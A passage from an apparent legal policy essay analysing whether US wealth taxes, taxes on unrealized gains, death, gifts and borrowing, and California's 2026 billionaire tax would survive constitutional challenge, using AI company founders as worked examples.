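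This method, designed mainly for taxes on wealth, gives the government a growing claim on an owner's stake and collects the money when she sells. With a 1 percent yearly tax, the government's claim is 1 percent of a founder's stake after one year and about 9.6 percent after ten, because each year's 1 percent applies to what remains hers. If she then sells for $20 billion, the government receives about $1.9 billion. If she sells for only $2 billion, it receives about $190 million. Nobody has to value the company before the sale, and the owner never pays on a gain that has disappeared.

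The method adapts less easily to a tax on gains. If the founder's shares cost her nothing, a single claim to 23.8 percent of them would collect exactly what today's ordinary capital gains tax collects when she sells. To copy Wyden's tax, the government would have to enlarge its claim each year in proportion to that year's gain, which would again require valuing the shares every year. A claim that grows at a fixed rate avoids yearly valuation, but it taxes the founder for holding shares rather than for their rise in value. She would owe something even if she sold at a loss, so the Sixteenth Amendment might not cover it.

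The government could instead defend the claim as an excise on the sale, like the stamp tax on George Thomas's railroad shares. A founder who never sold would never pay, unless Congress also collected at death. Challengers would answer that the claim works like a property tax, because it grows every year simply because she owns the shares. They might also call it a taking, although a right to cash at sale, without votes or board seats, resembles an unpaid tax bill much more than Sanders's stock tax.

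The outcome could depend on what the government holds before the founder sells her shares. If the government could sell its claim to an investor or enforce it against the shares' next owner, the claim would look like part of the founder's property. Congress would be safer with a tax due only when she sells, at a rate that rises with the number of years she has held the shares, even though she would pay the same amount either way.

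## An annual federal tax on net worth

Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026*, S. 4246, on March 26, 2026, with ten cosponsors, and Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would tax people every year on what they own minus what they owe, even if they had sold nothing and their shares had not risen. The dispute over unrealized gains therefore matters less here than the older question of what the Constitution means by a "direct" tax.

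### What the 2026 bills would charge

Households and trusts would pay 2 percent a year on net worth above $50 million and 3 percent on net worth above $1 billion, according to a summary from Warren's office. The top rate would rise to 6 percent if Congress enacted Medicare for All, a single public health insurance program. People who gave up US citizenship would pay 40 percent of their net worth above $50 million.

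Under Warren's bill, an Anthropic founder with $20 billion of stock and no debts would owe $589 million a year. She would owe $399 million from the 2 percent tax on wealth above $50 million and $190 million from the extra 1 percent on wealth above $1 billion. If her shares cost her nothing, she would have to sell about $773 million of them to pay, because she would also owe 23.8 percent capital gains tax on the sale. If her stake then fell to $8 billion, she would get a refund under Wyden's bill but owe another $229 million under Warren's.

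In a letter to Warren, the economists Saez and Zucman (2026) count about 260,000 households above the threshold and expect the tax to raise $514 billion in its first year and $6.17 trillion over ten. They assume that avoidance and evasion would cut payments by 15 percent, based on the average of four foreign studies. The studies found small responses in Sweden and Denmark, a medium-sized one in Colombia, and a large one in Switzerland, where a 1 percent tax lowered reported wealth by 23 to 34 percent. If Americans reacted as strongly as the Swiss, the revenue would fall by more than half. Saez and Zucman think the Swiss result is less reliable, partly because banks and other third parties in Switzerland don't systematically report assets.

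Warren has since tied the tax to AI. In a May essay, *Warren for TIME* (2026), she writes that AI billionaires "get rich off massive stock valuations" and avoid the tax they would owe on a salary of the same size. She adds that Americans helped create the technology through their writing, federally funded research and a shared electric grid. These fairness arguments don't affect the tax's constitutional category, because her bill treats a fortune in AI stock like one in oil or land.

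Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna introduced a rival bill on March 2. *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* (2026), a summary from Sanders's office, describes a 5 percent annual tax on the country's 938 billionaires. It lists Elon Musk's tax as $42 billion on a fortune of $833 billion. The Anthropic founder would owe roughly $1 billion a year. Sanders's office expects the tax to raise $4.4 trillion over a decade, part of which would fund a one-time $3,000 check for everyone in a household earning $150,000 or less. The Tax Foundation estimates closer to $3.3 trillion because of tax avoidance, according to Common Dreams' *How to Tax the Rich*.

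Another House bill, H.R. 2912, would tax net worth at 2 to 8 percent a year, with thresholds that rise with the median household's wealth, according to CongressDocket's summary. A third, from Representative Juan Vargas of California, would impose a one-time tax of 14.25 percent on net worth above $10 million. Vargas called it the Donald J. Trump Wealth Tax Act, after a proposal Trump made in 1999. Like Wyden's bill, all of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends.

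### The case that a wealth tax is direct

*Pollock* held in 1895 that a tax on personal property is direct if people owe it simply because they own the property. The official title of Jayapal's House bill describes nearly that kind of tax, "a tax on the net value of assets".

Supporters of a wealth tax usually answer with *Hylton*, the 1796 case that upheld the tax on carriages. But Alexander Hamilton, who defended that tax for the government, took a broader view of direct taxes than they do. His notes for the case list three kinds: head taxes, taxes on land and buildings, and general assessments on "the whole property of individuals" or on all their real or personal estate. A tax on net worth looks very much like a general assessment. Hamilton's notes are not law, and Justice Chase doubted that such an assessment was direct. Still, few founders wanted federal revenue more than Hamilton did,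 so his list is strong evidence that not everyone in 1796 limited direct taxes to those on heads and land.

Erik Jensen, a law professor, has made the fullest modern argument for reading "direct taxes" broadly. In *The Apportionment of "Direct Taxes"* (1997), he complains that courts have turned the apportionment rule into a "paper tiger". On his account, the founders thought a tax on whiskey was safe because people who object to it can drink less, so Congress gains nothing by setting the rate too high. People can't avoid a direct tax by changing what they buy, and Jensen argues that the founders required apportionment as a check on Congress instead. In a 2001 article, he reads the Sixteenth Amendment as exempting only taxes on incomes from that requirement.

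Robert Natelson, a scholar of the founding era, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 after studying eighteenth-century tax statutes and treatises. He found that lawyers of the time understood the difference between direct and indirect taxes well, and that direct taxes included much more than taxes on heads and land. This may help explain why nobody answered Rufus King's question at the Convention, since the delegates may have thought the answer was obvious. It is also possible that nobody had a precise answer.

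Jensen extends his theory to taxes on spending. In his view, a sales tax is indirect because it falls on a transaction, but a yearly tax on a person's total spending would be direct because it falls on the person. Brooks and Gamage dispute this extension in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax* (2021). They point out that the income tax already exempts much saving, such as contributions to retirement accounts, and so is partly a tax on spending. They argue that no court could say at what point another exemption would make the income tax unconstitutional.

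Their reply is convincing about spending. *Moore* also undercuts the idea that who pays a tax determines whether it is direct, because individuals pay the income tax and the majority still called it indirect. But a wealth tax can be direct without this part of Jensen's theory, because it falls on property, and a founder who earns and spends nothing would still owe it.

### The case that "direct" meant heads and land

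In *Why a Federal Wealth Tax is Constitutional*, Glogower, Gamage and Richards (2021) call the apportionment rule a "vestigial relic" of the founders' compromise on slavery. At the Convention, southern delegates wanted enslaved people to count toward seats in the House, and northern delegates objected. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania suggested that taxes should follow the same count, so that a state that gained seats would also owe more tax. The delegates then narrowed the rule to direct taxes. Twelve days later Morris wanted to drop it, saying he had meant it only "as a bridge" over a gulf they had now crossed.

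The brothers Akhil and Vikram Amar, constitutional scholars, made a similar historical argument for the government in *Moore*. They relied on *Hylton* and on the men who backed the carriage tax, including George Washington, who signed it. They reasoned that if the founding generation let Congress tax a carriage that its owner merely kept, direct taxes must be a small category of head and land taxes.

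The rule that direct taxes must be apportioned among the states came out of a bargain over slavery. That history is well documented and is a poor reason to extend the rule, but it does not repeal the clause. The Fourteenth Amendment replaced the formula for House seats after the Civil War and left the apportionment of direct taxes in place. The states later ratified the Sixteenth Amendment because they thought the rule still had force.

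Early congressional practice also poses a problem for the narrow view. In *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* (2023), Brooks and Gamage count five apportioned taxes before the end of 1861, the first four of which taxed enslaved people as well as land. Southern law generally treated enslaved people as property, so Congress was apportioning a tax on property other than land. Defenders of the narrow view can reply that the tax on enslaved people was a head tax. The best historical point in Warren's favor is that none of the five taxes covered money, goods or company shares.

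### The Excise Tax Canon

Brooks and Gamage accept that a tax on property "solely because of its ownership" is direct, but they argue that Warren's tax is a different kind of tax. They do not ask the Court to overrule *Pollock*. Gamage had advised Warren on an earlier version of her tax, and both men had advised Sanders.

Brooks and Gamage start from the overlap between the two constitutional categories of tax. A tax on selling oats burdens the oats, and a tax on running a sugar refinery burdens the refinery, so a court could describe either as a tax on property. In cases such as *Nicol* and *Flint*, the Supreme Court accepted Congress's choice to tax the activity. Brooks and Gamage call this practice the Excise Tax Canon, under which courts should not reclassify a tax as one on property if Congress designed it as a uniform tax on an activity, use or privilege connected with that property.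 They think *Pollock* broke the canon by treating a tax on income as a tax on the land or bonds behind it, and that the Sixteenth Amendment restored it.

This is a fair description of the older cases. It is harder to apply to net worth, because they have to name an activity. They choose "holding extreme levels of net worth" and offer three reasons for treating it as different from owning property.

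Warren's tax depends on the owner's total wealth, whereas a local property tax is based on the assessed value of a house, regardless of who owns it. Someone worth $51 million would owe Warren's tax on only $1 million, and if she gave that million to a poorer friend, nobody would owe tax on it. Yet the Supreme Court struck down the 1894 income tax despite its high exemption. Taking the owner's wealth into account may distinguish Warren's tax from a local property tax, but it doesn't show that she has done anything beyond owning property.

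They also point out that a person with a $100 million building and a $90 million loan would owe nothing under Warren's tax but would owe the full local property tax. This difference matters to landlords but hardly affects a founder without debts, whose net worth is the value of her stock and other possessions.

Their remaining reason is that a building stands in one state, so dividing a building tax among the states makes some sense, while a rich person's net worth may include property in several. This argument works well for buildings but badly for AI fortunes, because shares have no physical location. States have traditionally taxed shares where the owner lives, which is also where Warren's tax would apply to them.

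Brooks and Gamage find more support in *Patton v. Brady* (1902), in which the Supreme Court upheld an extra wartime tax on tobacco that had already left the factory. The Court called the tax an excise, even though a dealer owed it on goods he already owned. But it stressed the tobacco's "intended use", which was sale to smokers, so its reasoning may not cover shares that a founder intends never to sell.

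Their more recent work makes the argument harder to sustain. In an abstract that TaxProf Blog posted, *Gamage & Brooks* (2026) describes *Moore* as the start of a new constitutional era. It proposes that, to survive in this era, an excise must have a subject "distinct from ownership as such", and the taxpayer must be able to pay the tax out of what it covers. It also says that the nation's founders understood the taxing power more broadly. Warren's tax might meet the second condition, since a company founder could pay 3 percent by selling shares. It would probably fail the first, because holding a large fortune seems no different from owning one.

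### Where the present justices lean

The Court's recent opinions favor the challengers. In *Moore*, Kavanaugh described direct taxes as those on "persons or property" and indirect taxes as those on "activities or transactions". He was summarizing the law before deciding a different question, and he left wealth taxes open. But four other justices joined that summary, and a tax on net assets fits more naturally under "property".

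Sotomayor and Kagan joined the part of Roberts's 2012 opinion stating that taxes on personal property are direct. Neither is bound by it, and both might accept that a tax on net worth is different. The four justices who require realization would find it even harder to uphold the tax. If a rise in the price of shares is not income, a tax on the shares' whole value is not an income tax either, and Congress would have to defend it as an excise. None of the four has suggested that Congress could impose an excise on ownership. Jackson, who told her colleagues in *Moore* to be wary of blocking taxes that Congress has chosen, seems the most likely to uphold Warren's bill.

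A uniform wealth tax would therefore probably lose in the Supreme Court, and by more votes than a tax on unrealized gains. The 40 percent exit charge might do better because it applies only when a taxpayer chooses to give up citizenship. It would raise $7.98 billion if the founder left, but she would have much less reason to leave without the yearly tax.

### A tax that switches to apportionment

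The government could collect a wealth tax for years before the Supreme Court ruled on it, and might have to refund much of the money if the Court struck the tax down. The Court decided *Moore* more than six years after Congress enacted the repatriation tax. On Saez and Zucman's figures, six yearly payments of Warren's tax would total about $3.4 trillion.

Brooks and Gamage suggest that Congress include a fallback clause in the wealth tax law. The tax would start as a uniform excise, and if the Supreme Court ruled that it was a direct tax, the clause would turn it into an apportioned tax without a new vote. Apportionment would require higher rates in poorer states. Grants to those states would offset the higher rates, much as Canada and Australia send money to provinces or states that can raise less on their own.

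In the earlier example of two states with equal populations, a uniform tax raising $2 billion would collect about $1.98 billion from the rich state and $20 million from the poor one, which has $10 billion of taxable wealth. To collect as much from the rich state under apportionment, Congress would have to set both quotas at $1.98 billion. The rate in the poor state would be 19.8 percent, and the Treasury would take in $3.96 billion. It would then send $1.96 billion back to the poor state and keep $2 billion.

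The arithmetic works, but the effect on taxpayers depends on what the poor state does with its grant. If it refunds the money to the people who paid, a resident with $100 million of taxable wealth pays $19.8 million and gets back $19.6 million. Her net tax is about 0.2 percent, the same as under the uniform tax. But Brooks and Gamage would let state legislatures decide, and a legislature could spend the money on schools instead. The resident would then lose nearly a fifth of her taxable wealth in one year, and other wealthy residents would start moving out. If half the state's taxable wealth left, the rate on the rest would double.

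Brooks and Gamage also describe a method Congress used in 1798. It taxed houses and enslaved people at uniform rates, then made up the rest of each state's quota with a tax on land. A modern version would tax shares at one rate nationwide and vary only the real estate tax rate by state. The poor state in the example would need to raise another $1.96 billion from real estate. If its real estate were worth $500 billion, a rate of about 0.4 percent would be enough, but ordinary homeowners would pay most of the tax. Brooks and Gamage would exempt people below a wealth threshold, which shrinks the base and pushes the rate up again.

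The method does fix the problem of states without billionaires. Sanders's tax could not raise a quota in a state where nobody is worth $1 billion. Warren's threshold is low enough that every state probably has some taxpayers, and a supplementary tax on their land would widen the base.

A challenger would say that the grants undo the apportionment the Constitution requires. Brooks and Gamage answer that the Court has never connected apportionment to how Congress spends the money, and that the combined effects of federal taxing and spending are never evenly distributed among the states. They could also point to 1891, when Congress repaid the states the direct tax it had levied in 1861 and required them to hold some of the money for the people who had paid it. But that refund went to every state that had paid, and it came 30 years later. A refund written into the tax and sized to cancel the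 effect of apportionment is easier to attack as a uniform tax in disguise. General grants based on each state's ability to raise revenue would be safer, but they would match individual tax bills less closely.

Courts might also object to the fallback clause. Brooks and Gamage quote the law professor Michael Dorf, who warns that legislatures should draft such clauses with "great care" and that judges should not enforce one meant to coerce them. A clause that would impose a 20 percent rate in Mississippi if the justices struck down the uniform tax might look coercive. Senators from poorer states would also have doubts, since a later Congress could cancel the grants and keep the tax.

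Congress could test whether an annual tax on net worth is constitutional by enacting a small one first. Brooks and Gamage call this a trial balloon and note that historians think the government and Daniel Hylton arranged the carriage case for the same purpose. A yearly tax of 0.01 percent on net worth above $1 billion would cost the Anthropic founder $1.9 million. It would raise the same constitutional question as Warren's bill, but the government would have much less to refund if it lost.

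### Adjusting the income tax by wealth

In *A Constitutional Wealth Tax* (2020), Glogower proposes that Congress use a person's wealth to adjust her income tax instead of imposing a separate wealth tax. Under this approach, which he calls wealth integration, Congress could add to her taxable income, raise her rate, or reduce her credits.

If Congress added half a percentage point to the capital gains tax rate for each $1 billion of net worth, a founder worth $20 billion would pay 33.8 percent instead of the usual 23.8 percent. If she sold $1 billion of stock that had cost her nothing, she would owe $338 million. An investor worth $1 billion would owe $243 million on the same sale.

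This tax has a strong constitutional basis because it falls only on income that the founder has realized. Her wealth affects the rate, as marriage and children already do. Net worth itself already affects income tax in one case, since people whose debts exceed their assets can exclude some forgiven debt from their income. In *Maxwell v. Bugbee* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a New Jersey tax on shares that a nonresident left at death, even though the state calculated the amount using his property elsewhere, which it could not tax.

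But the founder would owe nothing extra on her shares in a year when she sold none. If her only income that year were a $1 million salary, even a 100 percent rate would collect only $1 million, compared with the $589 million she would owe under Warren's proposal. Denying her credits would do no better, because she can lose only the credits she has.

Adding to her taxable income would close that gap. If Congress treated 8 percent of her net worth as income each year, she would have $1.6 billion of extra income and owe $592 million on it at the top rate of 37 percent, almost exactly Warren's figure. Brooks and Gamage proposed something similar in 2021, a tax on the income that Congress presumes a fortune earns. But the $1.6 billion would be a legal fiction in a year when her shares paid no dividend and fell in price. The four justices who require realization would surely reject the tax, and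 others might consider it a wealth tax in substance. The version of Glogower's method that most closely reproduces a wealth tax is therefore also the most likely to be struck down if a wealth tax is.

Glogower argues that the Court gains little by forbidding a wealth tax if Congress can reach the same economic result by adjusting the income tax. He adds that the Court could not forbid both without endangering ordinary features of the income tax. Brooks and Gamage agree with the logic but think it is dangerous to ask judges to look past a tax's form to its economic effect, as the *Pollock* majority did.

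The rate adjustment would survive that kind of scrutiny better than the others because it would collect tax only after a sale, but it would also give the founder another reason not to sell.

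## Taxes on sales, gifts, inheritances and loans

A founder can put off selling her shares for as long as she lives, but eventually she will sell them, give them away or leave them to someone. Congress may tax any of these transfers without apportionment. The Supreme Court upheld such taxes on inheritances in 1900, on sales of shares in 1904 and on gifts in 1929. These taxes still have practical weaknesses, because present law lets large gains escape income tax and the owner usually chooses when a taxable event happens.

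### Taxing the act of transfer

The 1898 war tax that applied to James Nicol's oats and George Thomas's railroad shares also covered legacies of personal property. Edwin Knowlton's executors sued, arguing among other things that the tax on legacies was an unapportioned direct tax. In *Knowlton v. Moore* (1900), Justice Edward White ruled that such taxes fall on the "transmission from the dead to the living" and not on the property itself. Challengers had also claimed that only the states could tax inheritances, because state law governs them. White called this a fallacy, as the Supreme Court recalled in *Snyder v. Bettman* (1903).

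Thomas could have avoided the stamp tax by keeping his shares, but an excise can be valid even when the event it taxes is inevitable, as death is. The government's lawyers pointed this out when a Pennsylvania man named Bromley challenged the gift tax of 1924.

In *Bromley v. McCaughn* (1929), Bromley's lawyers argued that property is just the sum of an owner's rights, so a tax on any essential right is a tax on property. Justice Harlan Stone replied that the gift tax touched only one power of ownership, unlike a tax that falls on an owner "merely because he is owner". Justice George Sutherland, dissenting with two colleagues, thought giving property away was unlike using a carriage, because a gift ends the owner's whole connection with the property. Congress has taxed gifts continuously since 1932.

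### How the gains escape

A founder who sells zero-cost shares pays 23.8 percent of the price in federal tax. If she borrows against them instead, she owes no tax, because the tax code requires a "disposition" before taxing a gain, and courts do not count a loan as one. Heath (2024), in *Taxing "Borrow" in "Buy/Borrow/Die"*, traces this to *Woodsam Associates v. Commissioner* (1952). Mrs. Wood had borrowed heavily against a property that had risen in value, and her company later lost it to the lender. When the IRS taxed the company on the gain, it argued that Wood should have paid the tax when she took out the loan. The appeals court disagreed, because she still owned the property after borrowing.

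A founder who wants $1 billion to spend would have to sell about $1.31 billion of stock and pay $312 million in tax. If she instead borrows at 5 percent, lets the interest build up, and the share price stays flat, the debt takes between five and six years to use up the tax savings. If the shares rise as fast as the interest, the debt never uses them up. In 2022, Elon Musk planned to borrow $12.5 billion against his Tesla shares to buy Twitter, though he eventually financed the purchase in other ways. Heath also cites ProPublica's estimate that Musk's federal income tax from 2014 to 2018 equaled 3.27 percent of the growth in his wealth.

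When the founder dies, nobody owes income tax on the gain up to that point, for two reasons (Tax Policy Center, 2025). A transfer at death is not a sale, so her estate owes no income tax on it. Section 1014 of the tax code also resets the cost of the shares to their market value at her death, so her heirs owe tax only on any later rise. They can sell some of the shares at once and repay her loans.

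The estate tax still applies. The tax law *H.R. 1* (2025) set the exemption at $15 million per person for 2026, and the top rate is 40 percent. But a founder who leaves everything to a husband who is a US citizen postpones that tax until he dies. His cost basis in the shares also resets to their value at her death, so he could sell them all the next day and owe neither estate tax nor capital gains tax.

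The recipient of a gift, by contrast, takes over the giver's cost, so the gain remains taxable when the recipient sells. But the gift tax depends on the value on the day of the gift. A founder who put $10 million of shares into a trust for her children when her company was young, and kept no interest in them, used up $10 million of her exemption. Even if the shares are now worth $10 billion, none of the growth is subject to estate tax when she dies. AI companies have grown so fast that early gifts can save a family more tax than any other part of its planning.

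### What a $100 billion estate would owe

Suppose an unmarried founder dies in 2026 with $100 billion of shares that cost her nothing, and leaves them to her children. The table compares current law with two versions of a rule that treats death as a sale. One version taxes the gain at today's capital gains rate, and the other at 40.8 percent, which ITEP gives as the top rate on other income. Both assume that the estate can deduct the income tax as a debt before calculating the estate tax.

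| | Present law | Death as a sale, 23.8% | Death as a sale, 40.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | $0 | $23.8 billion | $40.8 billion |
| Estate tax | $40.0 billion | $30.5 billion | $23.7 billion |
| Total tax | $40.0 billion | $54.3 billion | $64.5 billion |
| Left for the heirs | $60.0 billion | $45.7 billion | $35.5 billion |

The middle column also shows what her family would face if she sold everything the day before she died. Keeping everything until death saves them $14.3 billion. The saving is smaller than the $23.8 billion of income tax because the money she would have paid in income tax stays in her estate, where the estate tax takes 40 percent of it.

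### Treating death as a sale

The *Equal Tax Act* (2026), which Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced on March 17 with three cosponsors, would produce roughly the results in the last column. It would end the lower rates on capital gains for income above $1 million and treat every gift or bequest as a sale at market value. The first $1 million of gain at death and any shares left to charity would be exempt. A surviving spouse would take over the founder's original cost basis and owe tax when selling the shares. Heirs to an unlisted company could pay the income tax in up to five yearly installments, but heirs to listed shares could not. The bill had made no progress by the time congress.wiki (2026) summarized it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends.

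Whether death can realize a gain is disputed. A founder who dies receives nothing, so the four justices in *Moore* who require realization might not uphold a tax on the gain as an income tax. But the government could defend it as an excise on the transfer of the shares. *Knowlton* allows Congress to tax that transfer on the shares' whole value, so Congress should also be able to tax it on only the part that is gain. Markey's bill puts the tax in the income tax code, but a court could still treat it as an excise.

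The tax would very probably survive on that ground. If it did not, Congress could collect the same $54.3 billion from this estate by raising the estate tax rate to about 54 percent. The higher rate would be less targeted, because it would also apply to people who had already paid income tax on their gains.

One provision of Markey's bill is more vulnerable. It would treat shares as sold once a trust had held them continuously for 30 years, even if nobody had died, given anything away or sold a share. Congress would have a good reason for the rule, since a trust could otherwise hold a founder's early gifts for generations. But the rule would tax a gain merely because time had passed, so its constitutionality would depend on the question that *Moore* left open.

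Congress could avoid that question by making heirs use the founder's original cost to calculate their gain, as people who receive gifts already do. In *Taft v. Bowers* (1929), the giver had paid $1,000 for shares that were worth $2,000 when he gave them away, and the recipient later sold them for $5,000. The Supreme Court allowed Congress to tax the recipient on the full $4,000 gain. Congress adopted a similar rule for inheritances in 1976 and repealed it in 1980. Such a rule would be constitutionally safe because the heir would owe tax only after a real sale, but she could hold the shares and borrow against them, as the founder did.

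### Higher rates on sales

Raising the capital gains rate carries the least constitutional risk, because the tax applies after the founder has sold her shares and has the money. Markey's bill would raise the rate to 40.8 percent on large gains, and Senator Van Hollen's plan would raise it to 35.8 percent.

A higher rate also makes borrowing more attractive. At 40.8 percent, the founder who wants $1 billion would have to sell about $1.69 billion of stock. Interest on the same 5 percent loan would take nearly 11 years to equal the tax, again assuming that the share price does not change. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026) predicts that many wealthy households would sell less or later if tax rates on investment gains rose.

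### Taxing loans

Two bills would tax the borrowing itself. Both are named ROBINHOOD, short for Redistribution of Billions by Instituting New High-Income Obligations on Overlooked Debt.

Representative Dan Goldman of New York introduced the House version, the *ROBINHOOD Act*, in December 2025. It would impose a 20 percent excise tax on loans secured by capital assets, such as shares, if the borrower's income exceeds $400,000. Goldman, an heir to the Levi's fortune, said the bill would raise his own taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Levi's Heir in Congress Pushes End to Tax Loophole for Ultrarich*.

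This tax is very likely a valid excise, because borrowing against shares is a single power of ownership, like giving them away. The 1898 law also taxed mortgages and pledges that secured loans. But many founders would escape Goldman's bill. It exempts margin loans, a common way to borrow against listed shares, and a founder who draws a small salary and sells nothing might fall below its $400,000 income threshold. The bill would also tax investors who had no gain, because the amount of tax depends only on the loan.

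The Senate's *ROBINHOOD Act of 2026*, which Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona introduced in June, would treat a loan as a realization of gains. It covers the same billionaires and very high earners as Wyden's bill. A borrower would have to choose assets with gains at least equal to the loan, and the bill would treat them as sold on the last day of the year. A founder who borrowed $1 billion would owe $238 million. Her tax basis in the shares would rise by $1 billion, so she would not pay twice on the same gain.

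The bill also covers unsecured loans, which answers an objection from Edward McCaffery, the law professor who named the strategy "buy/borrow/die". According to Heath, McCaffery thought a tax on borrowing against appreciated assets would only push people toward unsecured debt or toward pledging assets that had not risen in value.

In *No More Tax-Free Lunch for Billionaires*, Liscow and Fox (2024) proposed taxing billionaires when they borrow against their assets. The borrower would first subtract what she paid for the assets. In an interview with Tax Notes, they gave the example of a billionaire who borrows $10 billion against assets that cost $1 billion and pays tax on $9 billion.

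Lawyers disagree about whether a loan can realize a gain. Heath argues that taxing gains when the owner borrows would avoid the constitutional doubts about taxing them every year. A founder who borrows gets cash she can spend, which a rise in the share price does not give her, but she also takes on an equal debt and still owns the same shares. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* warns that the Court once doubted whether embezzled money was income, largely because the thief had to pay it back. The Court later changed its mind, but today's justices could revive that reasoning for loans.

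The government's better defense of Gallego's bill is that it works like an excise on borrowing. If the founder has enough gains, her tax is 23.8 percent of the loan, close to Goldman's 20 percent. That defense is weaker for loans made before enactment. The bill treats those as a single new loan issued on January 1, 2027, so a founder could owe tax without having done anything after Congress acted.

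### The small-business stock exclusion

Section 1202 of the tax code lets founders, employees and early investors exclude some or all of their gain on shares in a small company. The 2025 law raised the limit on the company's gross assets from $50 million to $75 million, and it allows part of the benefit to shareholders who hold their shares for three years, instead of requiring more than five (Bloomberg Law, *Expanded Tax Break in GOP Law Has Startups Talking Restructuring*, 2026). The asset limit applies when the company issues the shares, so early shares can keep the benefit even if the company later becomes worth a trillion dollars.

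For shares issued after July 4, 2025, an owner can exclude up to $15 million of gain or ten times what she paid for them, whichever is greater. Bloomberg Government's *Beware of the Measurement Gaps in New Small Business Stock Rules* (2026) notes that the $15 million limit will rise with inflation from 2027. Because of the ten-times limit, the law firm Baker McKenzie says the exclusion could be as much as $750 million per company.

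The exclusion hardly matters to the richest founders. For shares issued before July 5, 2025, the usual cap is $10 million, which saves $2.38 million in federal tax, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. That is about 0.01 percent of a $20 billion stake. The exclusion matters much more to early investors. Someone who put $5 million into a qualifying AI startup in 2026 and sold for $100 million after five years could exclude $50 million of her $95 million gain and save $11.9 million. The cap applies to each taxpayer separately, so a founder can multiply it by giving shares to relatives or trusts before a sale.

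Ramzanali lists repeal of the exclusion among his 34 options, and the Billionaires Income Tax Act would curb the exclusion along with other tax breaks. Repeal would have a strong constitutional basis because the owner has sold her shares and realized the gain, and Congress may withdraw an exclusion it has granted. Investors who bought shares because of the exclusion could object that Congress had changed the rules after they invested, but the Court rejected a stronger objection in *Carlton*, where Congress had changed the law after the sale.

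### Waiting for the money

A tax on transfers may collect nothing for decades. If Congress wanted money soon to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, it would have to borrow against future revenue from a tax that a later Congress might repeal. The estate tax lapsed in 2010, and the estates of people who died that year could choose to pay none. Heath calls the owner's power to wait for a friendlier Congress "political optionality" and considers it a defect of the usual remedies, including repeal of the reset of an asset's tax basis at death.

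Owners can also choose which year to sell. A founder who has lost money on another investment can sell some of her AI shares in the same year and use the loss to reduce her taxable gain. Congress could charge her for the delay when she sells, as Wyden's bill would for private assets, but that would not make her sell sooner.

Of the four proposals, only the tax at death reaches a founder who neither sells nor borrows. Without it, higher rates on sales and a tax on loans would give her more reason to hold her shares until she dies, when the reset would erase her taxable gain.

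## California's rejected billionaire tax and the power of the states

A state can tax a founder's shares without waiting for her to sell them or die. The apportionment rule binds only Congress, so a state may tax wealth if its own constitution allows it. Local governments in every state tax homes simply because people own them, and Florida charged residents a small yearly tax on stocks and bonds until 2007. In November 2026 Californians voted on a much larger tax, Proposition 40, sponsored by a union of health workers. It would have taken 5 percent of every billionaire's fortune once, mostly to replace federal money cut from health care for the poor.

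California's constitution limits taxes on intangible property, such as shares, to 0.4 percent and requires property taxes to be uniform, according to Walczak's *Constitutional Flaws of California’s Proposed Wealth Tax*. On a $20 billion stake in Anthropic, the limit allows a tax of $80 million, but Proposition 40 would have charged $1 billion. The official ballot text, the California Secretary of State's *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act*, therefore included a constitutional amendment to authorize this one tax.

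The sponsors also called the tax an excise on the activity of "sustaining excessive accumulations of wealth", much like the label that David Gamage, one of the drafters, had suggested for a federal wealth tax. Walczak makes the same objection here, that this activity is just owning a fortune. But the label mattered less in California, because the amendment would have allowed the tax even as a tax on property.

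### How the tax would have worked

The tax covered people who lived in California on January 1, 2026, and applied to their net worth on December 31 of that year. It generally left out real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. The rate rose from zero at $1 billion to the full 5 percent at $1.1 billion, where the tax was $55 million. Taxpayers could spread the payments over five years for an extra charge.

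Listed shares counted at their market price. For private companies, Kaufman Legal Group's *2026 Billionaire Tax Act* (2025), the version that lawyers filed for the sponsors, started with book value plus 7.5 times average yearly profit. That formula would badly undervalue an AI developer that loses money, so the filing also set a minimum. A company was worth at least the valuation implied by any funding round in the past two years, unless the owner had clear and convincing evidence that it was worth less. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, Greg Brockman would have owed roughly $1.3 billion if he lived in California on January 1.

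Rauh and Friedman object in *The Economic Treachery Masquerading As California’s Fiscal Policy* that companies are often worth less than their last funding round implied. They have a point, because investors in such rounds usually buy shares with protections that founders' shares lack.

The filed text also presumed that an owner's share of a private company was at least as large as her share of the votes. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a $10 billion startup but holds half the votes. California would have valued her stake at $5 billion instead of $1 billion and taxed her $250 million, a quarter of the stake's real value, unless she could disprove the presumption.

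An owner who owed more tax than all her publicly traded assets were worth could defer the tax, under a version of the reserve account that Gamage and two other drafters had proposed for hard-to-value assets. The state would then collect 5 percent of whatever she later took out of the private holding, even if she had moved away and most of the holding's growth had come after she left.

### The AI fortunes within reach and the ones that left

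The drafters expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. According to the National Taxpayers Union, which opposed the tax, the drafters calculated 5 percent of $2.2 trillion in billionaire wealth and subtracted 10 percent for tax avoidance.

Some of that wealth had already left California. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, counted six billionaires, worth $536 billion together, who publicly left after the sponsors filed the measure in October 2025 and before the residency date. Rauh and Friedman name Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, among those who moved. Based on Forbes's December 2026 figures, the tax on those two would have been about $23 billion. Some of these moves might not have counted, though. The Tax Foundation notes that many Californians have claimed to move and later learned that they were still California residents for tax purposes.

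Each Anthropic founder who lived in California on January 1 would have owed more than $1 billion after the company's listing. The tax would not have applied to most of the $270 billion in options and share awards held by Anthropic's employees, because few of them are billionaires. It also would not have applied to Elon Musk, who lives in Texas.

Economists disagreed about whether the state would gain revenue overall. In *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, Jaros and Rauh (2026) estimated that the tax would collect about $30 billion, partly because they allowed for the chance that courts would strike it down. After subtracting the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay, they estimated a net loss of $38.9 billion, which implies about $69 billion of lost income tax in present value. In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimated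 $100 billion of revenue with comparatively minor losses. Saez had advised the sponsors without pay, and Rauh campaigned against the measure.

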